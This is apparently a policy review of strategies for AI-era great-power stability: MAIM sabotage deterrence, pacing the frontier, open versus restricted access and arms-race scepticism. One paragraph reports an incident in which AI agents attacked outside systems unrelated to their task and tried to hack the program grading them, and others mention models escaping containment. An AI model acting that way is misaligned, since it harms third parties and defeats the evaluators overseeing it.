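Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that conditions designed for deterrence by retaliation therefore don't apply. For example,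 a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it.

They are right about that condition, but the change makes waiting riskier. A government that is unsure whether a nuclear attack has begun can wait, because its submarines will survive to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a government that waits to be sure a rival is close to superintelligence may lose its only chance to act. Iran is also a weak precedent, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

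Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But whoever shuts down a power grid knows that the act is hostile, whereas a company that hands a few more research tasks to AI each month is doing ordinary business and may not know when a foreign government will decide it has gone too far.

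*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Those activities are easier to watch, but this earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

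Threats to take the lower steps are more credible, but those steps are the least likely to stop a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare operations against rivals' technology, so the lower steps need no new policy. On the upper steps, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state could also threaten to retaliate for sabotage, and Hatz describes an earlier proposal to use such threats to keep the peace between AI powers.

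*Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The episode shows that governments think about such attacks. But the United States did not attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can recover by going back to a saved copy of a model. In two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace.

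Better algorithms would shorten the delay caused by sabotage. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A developer that lost half its chips could then make up the loss through better methods alone in about seven and a half months, and one that lost nine tenths could do so in just over two years. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, recovery would take under four months in the first case and one year in the second. An attack would also slow research, which needs chips for experiments, so recovery through better methods alone would take longer than this. But the victim would probably buy new chips as well, and the faster methods improve, the more often an attacker would have to strike.

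### Whether a rival would notice in time

Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. China has capable spies and American AI companies have weak security, so China could probably follow their technical work. Delaney also expects the move to AI-run research to take months or years. MAIM works best if this move happens at a moderate speed. China might notice a much faster move too late, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead, in which case China would have no need to attack.

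One counterpoint in the analysis is that a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump in ability and catch China unawares, though Delaney would find this surprising because progress has been fairly steady. China could also miss the danger by working on different designs when the American approach succeeds, because influential people there are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even a government that knows exactly what a rival has built may not foresee what it will be able to do.

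AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives more weight to surprise, because new methods may matter as much as the chips and data centres that spies can follow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than comparable American models. The release surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. This is good evidence that intelligence services can miss an algorithmic advance, but weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for dominance, since R1 brought a follower closer to the leaders. However, Washington learned of R1 because DeepSeek published it, and a laboratory that meant to dominate its rivals would not publish its model.

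The doctrine's answer to a secret algorithm is to threaten the data centre that runs it. Running 10,000 artificial researchers would take a large data centre, which rivals can find and attack. But the owner of an existing data centre could switch it from serving customers to running the algorithm, and satellite images would not show the change. A rival that cannot tell which facility matters must either do nothing or attack many harmless ones. An attack would not destroy the algorithm either, because the researchers who devised it would still know it and could start again wherever they found enough chips.

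Stealing the method might work better. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts the theft of a trained model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals. The same reasoning applies to algorithms, and theft need not damage anything. Theft would help China less than the United States, since China has less compute with which to use what it steals. It would also leave two states, instead of one, able to lose control of the technology.

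If dangerous AI eventually needs so little compute that a small site is enough, there will also be no visible target to sabotage. The same defender suggests that states might then agree to keep their compute concentrated. Each side would have to check that the other was complying, but MAIM's appeal was that it could work without a treaty.

False alarms are the opposite danger. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence and starts sabotage. China, expecting such mistakes, would have a reason to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that their measures would at least give rivals ways to communicate. They add that most projections allow months or years between the start of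 a recursion and superintelligence, though MIRI notes that others find a much faster process plausible. Their reply does not address how MAIM itself makes misjudgement more likely, since a state that expects sabotage will, as AI Frontiers notes, try to hide its progress and spread false information about it.

### Whether the threat would stop a determined state

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early critique from RAND, asks why a state would give in to a threat of sabotage. The state loses its programme if it stops, and also if it carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

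A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a government values dominance at 100 times the cost of the project, and the only penalty for failure is the money spent. It will go ahead unless it believes sabotage has more than a 99 per cent chance of success. If the chance is 90 per cent, the government must also expect further damage worth at least ten times the project's cost before it holds back. A threat only to spoil the project is therefore unlikely to be enough. The rival would have to threaten wider harm, which is more dangerous and harder to believe.

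Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These benefits would do more to slow a race than to prevent it.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a more pessimistic argument about a "suicide region," in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but each fears the other's victory more. Each side races even if the chance of disaster is high, because everyone would suffer the disaster but only the winner would gain supremacy. Either side may even release an unfinished system to be first.

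Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same temptation. They warn that officials might accept a more than ten per cent risk of losing control, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic test at three in a million. But the Lowy argument gives a government only two choices, to win or to be defeated. If sabotage works, the government can also make sure that nobody wins. The Lowy argument is much stronger if sabotage fails, or if a state could reach superintelligence before it was attacked. The threat of sabotage might then make a state hurry, since, as Mazarr and his colleagues pointed out, the first state to reach superintelligence could prevent its rivals from attacking at all.

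How governments judge the danger also matters. In a mathematical model from RAND, they decide whether to race by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. According to RAND's summary, the two powers could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, or both could conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. The suicide region is therefore only one possible outcome.

Delaney tried to estimate how often MAIM would actually work. The estimate has three steps:

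- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
- a 60 per cent chance that it would then cause at least six months' delay through sabotage
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, but because every step has to succeed, even an 80 per cent chance for each would give only about 51 per cent overall.

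### The argument since AI began to speed up AI research

By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably visible, because AI coding agents had become so important in building AI. This makes the central fear behind MAIM easier for governments to believe. It also makes the doctrine's proposed line harder to apply, since AI already does part of the research and nobody can say exactly when its share becomes intolerable.

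China appears to be paying attention. In September, its minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to Gunitsky (2026) in *We’re all going to die?*. The country's internet regulator also warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments meant to contain them. Mazarr had earlier noted that Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. The two reports are compatible, since a government can fear for its infrastructure without yet fearing subjugation, but the newer one suggests that the Chinese government would not be slow to take alarm.

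*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes adding a different threat. States would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by breaking it. A state with a decisive lead could ignore the punishment, but Manheim answers that a future superintelligence might use the agreement as a guide to putting things right. That is a lot to hope for, since nobody yet knows what values such a system would have.

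Researchers at RAND have developed an alternative that reverses much of MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Fortified data centres, a provocation under MAIM, would calm both sides under Mazarr's plan.

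Like the risk of preventive war, the choice between the two plans depends largely on how suddenly AI progress adds to a state's power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers the chance to dominate. In that case, resilience would be the safer policy. But Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change this. If a rival crossed one, a state could be hopelessly behind even with all its data centres intact, and it would then have to rely on its nuclear weapons.

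## The case for keeping a lead and slowing the spread

Supporters of the third view of AI and peace think the United States and other democracies should lead in AI and delay its spread to rivals and small groups. They believe that advanced AI is safer when few actors have it, that a democratic lead deters aggression, and that being ahead of rivals leaves time for caution. In 2026 they began to disagree about how to use that lead.

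### From a healthy lead to an entente

Aschenbrenner sets out his plan for a healthy lead in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. He warns that dictators could use superintelligence to conquer other countries and gain total control of their own, and that rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. He accepts that haste is dangerous but blames close races for it. He argues that a state with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can stop to deal with a dangerous system. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because the leader takes more risk when a competitor is close behind, but the model leaves out attacks between competitors.

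In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly, and deny adversaries the chips and machinery they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to further competition. In May 2026 Anthropic still argued that democracies had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid squandering it. The company also thought a lead would make safety talks with China more likely.

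### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Four months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. Since about that summer, he wrote, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and it could come to advance faster than people's ability to control it. An incident at OpenAI had also alarmed him. A swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

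He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean an end to training. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
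2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added principles for American law, including a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. He restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He again rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

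Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead, since Chinese projects could otherwise pull ahead. In July an Anthropic executive put that lead at six to nine months, and thought it would have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained their models on the outputs of American ones, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Even nine months is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. And if the United States used its whole lead for safety, the two countries would end up level, leaving no lead for deterrence.

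Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the gap between the time needed to make superintelligence safe and the time available is far larger than Amodei does. Lifland, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree more about how difficult it is to make superintelligence safe than about China. If one extra year of work is enough, a lead can provide most of that time, but no plausible lead can provide ten years.

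Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in order to set an example of safety, which draws others into racing toward both.

### The dangers and benefits of wide access

Amodei points out that the risk from an AI system depends heavily on its developer. Whether someone can use the system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether it escapes control depends partly on how carefully the developer trained it. If hundreds of organizations can build such a system, rather than three, it is more likely that at least one of them will be careless enough to endanger the public.

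Fast algorithmic progress increases the number of groups that can afford to train an advanced AI system. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a system that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $12 million to match in four years, even if chips get no cheaper. Most governments and many private groups could afford that. If each owner of the system has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe, by misuse or by accident, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 26 per cent with three owners and 95 per cent with thirty.

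The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that limiting access is not enough by itself, since three owners with that record would still be intolerably dangerous. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at one of the leading companies. The calculation assumes that no owner can limit the damage another causes, an assumption that advocates of wide access dispute.

Their case is mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for such models in a 2024 essay. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends the essay as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta releases them. Zuckerberg expected that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater compute to check small malicious groups. At a meeting in Paris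 in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued that more people can find a system's faults when everyone can see how it works. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals can use an open system too, though he granted that faults in DeepSeek's open model were easier to spot than faults in ChatGPT.

There are reasonable arguments for both wide and restricted access, and the balance between them probably differs by field. Defenders can often repair software within days but need months to make a vaccine, so wide access looks more dangerous in biology than in computing. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because a company can publish a closed model later but can't recall an open one. However, while algorithms keep improving, others will eventually reach the same ability by themselves, so restrictions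 only give defenders time to prepare.

Keeping AI in few hands also gives those few a great deal of power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial racing is harmful but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Amodei's reasons may still be right, but his company's commercial interest is a good argument for having a government set the limits. A government with sole control of such systems, however, would raise the danger of tyranny that Katzke and Futerman describe.

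Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, has a similar fear about American companies. In a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he imagines a future in which a few firms control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He expects AI to overtake him at his speciality within a year, but keeps working on it because other companies would carry on without him.

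### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Critics immediately objected that slowing down, as Amodei proposed, would help China. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose argues that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but a country that loses the lead in AI may never recover it because better systems build better systems. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that a country can win by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and Leavy thinks Amodei's rules would stop American companies from competing with it.

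*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, concludes that the United States could pace frontier AI research without giving up too much security. Pacing means running this research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute it may use, while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack assumes that a slower pace is safer and examines only its effect on American security. He thinks the United States' main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, and that its lead of a few months in research matters much less.

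Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The advantage of one leading American laboratory over its Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 to one, and Parrack estimates that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. More chips allow more experiments and more artificial researchers at once, but speed increases less than the number of chips because some work has to wait for the results of other work. His figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

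By the same rule, the American laboratory could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29 per cent of its research compute and devote the rest to safety and security. With 57 per cent, twice what the Chinese laboratory has, it would still be 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow. This eases the problem in Amodei's plan, because a country with more chips can make up the months it loses. If the American laboratory fell three months behind and then returned to full speed, it would catch up in three to four months, unless the Chinese laboratory's better models had sped up its own research in the meantime.

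Parrack's second argument is that the United States could deploy more AI workers than China. Even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could run nine times as many workers, enough for several AI defenders against every AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. That assumes a single American research effort. If four American companies each matched the Chinese amount separately, the ratio would be 14.

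He adds that haste also has drawbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also of little use while foreign spies can copy the technology overnight, and a slower pace would leave time to secure the laboratories.

How well this argument holds up under fast algorithmic progress depends on what the compute is used for. In a contest decided by relative numbers, such as AI attackers against AI defenders, a new method that both sides have multiplies both forces and doesn't change the ratio. But some abilities are dangerous as soon as a rival has them at all. For those, the useful measure is how long the rival needs to acquire them, which faster progress shortens. The table shows both effects, assuming that both sides use the same methods, neither adds chips, and research speed follows the square-root rule.

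| Compute advantage | Research speed advantage | Rival's delay if the compute needed falls to a third each year | Rival's delay if it falls to a tenth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 1 | 5.5 | 37 months | 18 months |
| 9 to 1 | 3.0 | 24 months | 11 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 1.7 to 1 | 1.3 | 6 months | 3 months |

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remain divided. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry, since one Chinese laboratory with enough chips could match a leading American training run regardless of each country's total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can supply a few priority projects but adds that its smaller total limits how many companies can compete and how widely they can deploy their models. By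 Parrack's figures, a project with all of China's compute would have as much compute as an American laboratory with a ninth of the American total. Pooling would therefore shrink the advantage of the largest American laboratories and might erase that of the smaller ones.

The second objection, which would do the most damage to his case, is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. Scott Alexander had made a similar case in November 2025, based on a tenfold compute advantage, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimated that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, whereas decisions on chip exports could move the American advantage anywhere between 30 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. At 1.7 to 1, the United States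 would have very little room to slow down.

The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, which would be serious if Brose is right that nobody can regain a lost lead. Parrack estimates that research using Chinese models would have to go 1.9 times as fast as research using American models to offset the American laboratory's advantage in chips. A short loss of the lead would probably not create that large a gap, but a long one might if AI were doing most of the research.

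There is also reason to think that China would slow down if the United States did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar case for unilateral pacing. The effect would last only while China was following, and it would weaken as Chinese companies came closer to the frontier and relied more on their own discoveries.

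### How a lead looks from behind

Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but he finds the word "lead" too vague to guide policy. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and vehicles. AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories and trained units, not just models. He would worry about a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could not detect or recover from. A piece in Lawfare makes a related criticism of the race metaphor, arguing that AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, and that new weapons have usually spread fast to other countries able to make them.

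Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency, for fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because Amodei warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they kept control they could dominate democracies militarily. A better objection, in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, is that authoritarian rule at home doesn't by itself make a country a threat to others. The deterrence argument therefore needs evidence about China's aims abroad as well as about its system of government.

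China could see a large American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out, which would raise the risk of a preventive attack. Pacing should reduce that risk by slowing the shift of power. The entente probably increases it, because the coalition would seek military superiority and isolate its adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition.

The Chinese government objects to the whole approach. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes both exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. Equal access would serve China's interests as the country in second place, but the principle also appeals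 to many states that would otherwise have to take whatever AI the leader offered them.

Amodei's third step needs China's agreement, and his language may make that harder to get. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in Singapore's Straits Times, doubts that Beijing will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The terms are probably a greater obstacle than the tone. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington will have to use threats to get a mutual one. Amodei would keep the export controls during the talks, so China would have to slow down while behind, with no prospect of catching up. The two governments have found it easier to cooperate on matters that don't affect which country leads, such as the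 hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced in September 2026.

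## The case that rivalry is ordinary and change is slow

Amodei, Hendrycks and Katzke disagree about what a state should do with a lead in AI, but all three base their arguments on the possibility that AI will shift power abruptly. Scholars who hold the fourth view doubt that it will. They expect AI to change economies and armed forces a great deal, but only as fast as people can reorganise their work around it.

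### Whether military spending shows an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applies a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two states of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race if competition between them, not domestic politics, makes the military spending of both grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace treated growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

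Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals but argued that they spent far too little on military AI for an arms race. The American military spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

The American figures have since grown. In April 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, asked for $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the increase at 42 per cent. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects, together 3.4 per cent of the request. It lists another $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. According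 to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the budget of the office for autonomous warfare would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year.

But nearly all of this money was to come from a one-off $350 billion package outside the regular budget. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a package of that size was "not going to happen". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, but at least $9.4 billion of that is for missile defence. Without the package, the Pentagon's request would be about 8 per cent above this year's budget before adjusting for inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

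Rivalry with China also explains only part of the request. About $30 billion would repair barracks and other buildings, and Rogers wanted any smaller package to cover the costs of Venezuela and Iran. Planned American spending on military AI is growing as fast as spending does in an arms race, but Congress has not agreed to fund most of it. The American budget alone also can't show whether there is a race, because the test requires abnormal growth in two countries.

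The test may also leave out the spending that worries rivals most. Four American technology companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, about 13 times what the Pentagon requested for AI. Scharre argues that private investment makes "arms race" a worse description, because little of it goes into weapons. That is right by definition, but a government that fears superintelligence fears those companies' data centres regardless of who funds them.

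Scharre still sees a risk in the competition, which he thinks is better described as a security dilemma. He warns that haste could lead armed forces to use AI they have not properly tested. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

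### Who gains from a military innovation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why some states benefit from a new way of fighting and others don't. A state needs enough money to acquire the equipment and enough organisational flexibility to use it well. Equipment that civilian industry also makes is usually cheaper and spreads faster. Adapting the organisation is hardest when an innovation changes what an armed force considers its main task or threatens the status of the officers who run it.

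The aircraft carrier shows how an inventor can lose its advantage. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy was the world's best at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields that could attack by themselves. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

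*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) applies the theory to AI designed for particular tasks. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to copy. Some uses, such as analysing drone video, also fit easily into existing organisations because they threaten nobody's career. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones fits less easily because it threatens the pilots who lead an air force. The table shows who would gain from a sudden algorithmic advance, according to the theory.

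| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to copy | Nobody for long, since many states catch up quickly | States that reorganise first, whoever made the discovery |
| Expensive to copy | The richest states | Rich states that reorganise, possibly at the leader's expense |

Horowitz thought it unlikely that any country would get so far ahead in general AI that others could never catch up. But he thought the pressure to compete would remain whether advances spread slowly or quickly. If advances are hard to copy, states fear being left behind, and if they are easy to copy, states must hurry just to keep up.

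Recent American experience fits the theory's emphasis on organisation. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to acquire vast numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 it was struggling, partly because it had no permanent institutional home, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year, according to Defense One (2026). The much larger plan that replaced it includes $4.3 billion for training people and building the institutions to operate autonomous systems, about 8 per cent of the drone money. If Horowitz is right, the plan's success will depend more on this training and institution-building than on the number of drones.

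### Why wide use may matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, extends the argument from armed forces to whole economies. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, contrary to the common idea that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that makes it. A general-purpose technology does little for national productivity until many industries have redesigned their work around it, which has usually taken decades. Spreading it depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to different trades than on having a few brilliant inventors.

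In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and mechanised production through many industries. *Engines of power*, an article Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, makes a similar argument about electricity and war. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to make full use of electrification. Britain, with a stronger industry, became a leader in electrifying its armed forces.

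Slow change can still be enormous. Scharre notes that Europe, China and India had similar levels of industry per person in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing and China had 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Under Ding's theory, then, a country that adopts AI slowly could still fall far behind. The theory also implies that a sudden algorithmic advance would hardly change the balance of power for years, and might then help another country more than the one that made it. Horowitz allows for a faster effect if the advance suits existing equipment and organisations.

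This delay matters because the risk of preventive war depends on how fast power shifts. In the ten-period bargaining example, a sudden fall in the declining state's odds led to war, but the same fall spread over five periods did not. By the same formula, a fall over three periods still leads to war, but a fall over four does not. If each period is a year, an advance that takes two years to affect military strength would lead to war in this example, but one that takes decades would not. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the example shows why the speed of adoption can matter more than the speed of discovery.

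### Whether arms races lead to war

Even if the rivalry became an arms race, it would not necessarily lead to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) concludes from earlier research that arms races don't reliably cause war. The risk of war depends heavily on whether each side is responding to the other or both are simply modernising, and on whether the new weapons favour attack.

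Arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. The United States and China are established rivals, so the average risk across all arms races gives the sceptics little support. But the correlation doesn't prove that arming causes war, because rivals also arm when they already expect to fight.

Kempkey and colleagues mainly study smaller conflicts, such as civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They are almost certain that these conflicts speed up the development and spread of military AI, but do not estimate by how much. In Ukraine, the Avengers system scans drone video and identifies about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The war has cut development cycles from years to months, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from it. The researchers are much less sure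 that this acceleration makes war between great powers more likely, and call any increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". One reason is that cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed attacks by armoured vehicles ruinously expensive, which helps defenders.

Ukraine is evidence against the view that adoption is slow, because it shows that armed forces fighting for survival can evidently reorganise in months. Armed forces at peace are slower. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that American training and doctrine have absorbed the lessons of modern battlefields slowly and incompletely. A country at peace may therefore fall behind a rival at war even if both have the same technology.

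### How talk of a race sustains it

Some sceptics think talk of an AI arms race helps create one. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes declarations of an arms race as mostly political rhetoric, often used to press for more spending. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe how such rhetoric can become self-confirming. Officials cite a race to justify spending, export restrictions and new institutions, then cite those measures as proof of the race.

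Liu and Widder studied how American government documents, Chinese state media, Reddit and the Chinese forum Zhihu discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials took its success as a sign that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Zhihu users pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, while Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price. Even though R1 was efficient, American officials argued that models like it made building data centres more urgent.

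The study shows that officials on both sides could fit the same event into a story they already believed. It can't show how much of the spending would disappear if they stopped talking about a race, since companies also build data centres to make money. A rivalry that began with exaggerated fears can still do harm. But governments that want to calm it could start by changing how they describe it, which is easier than agreeing on limits to algorithms.

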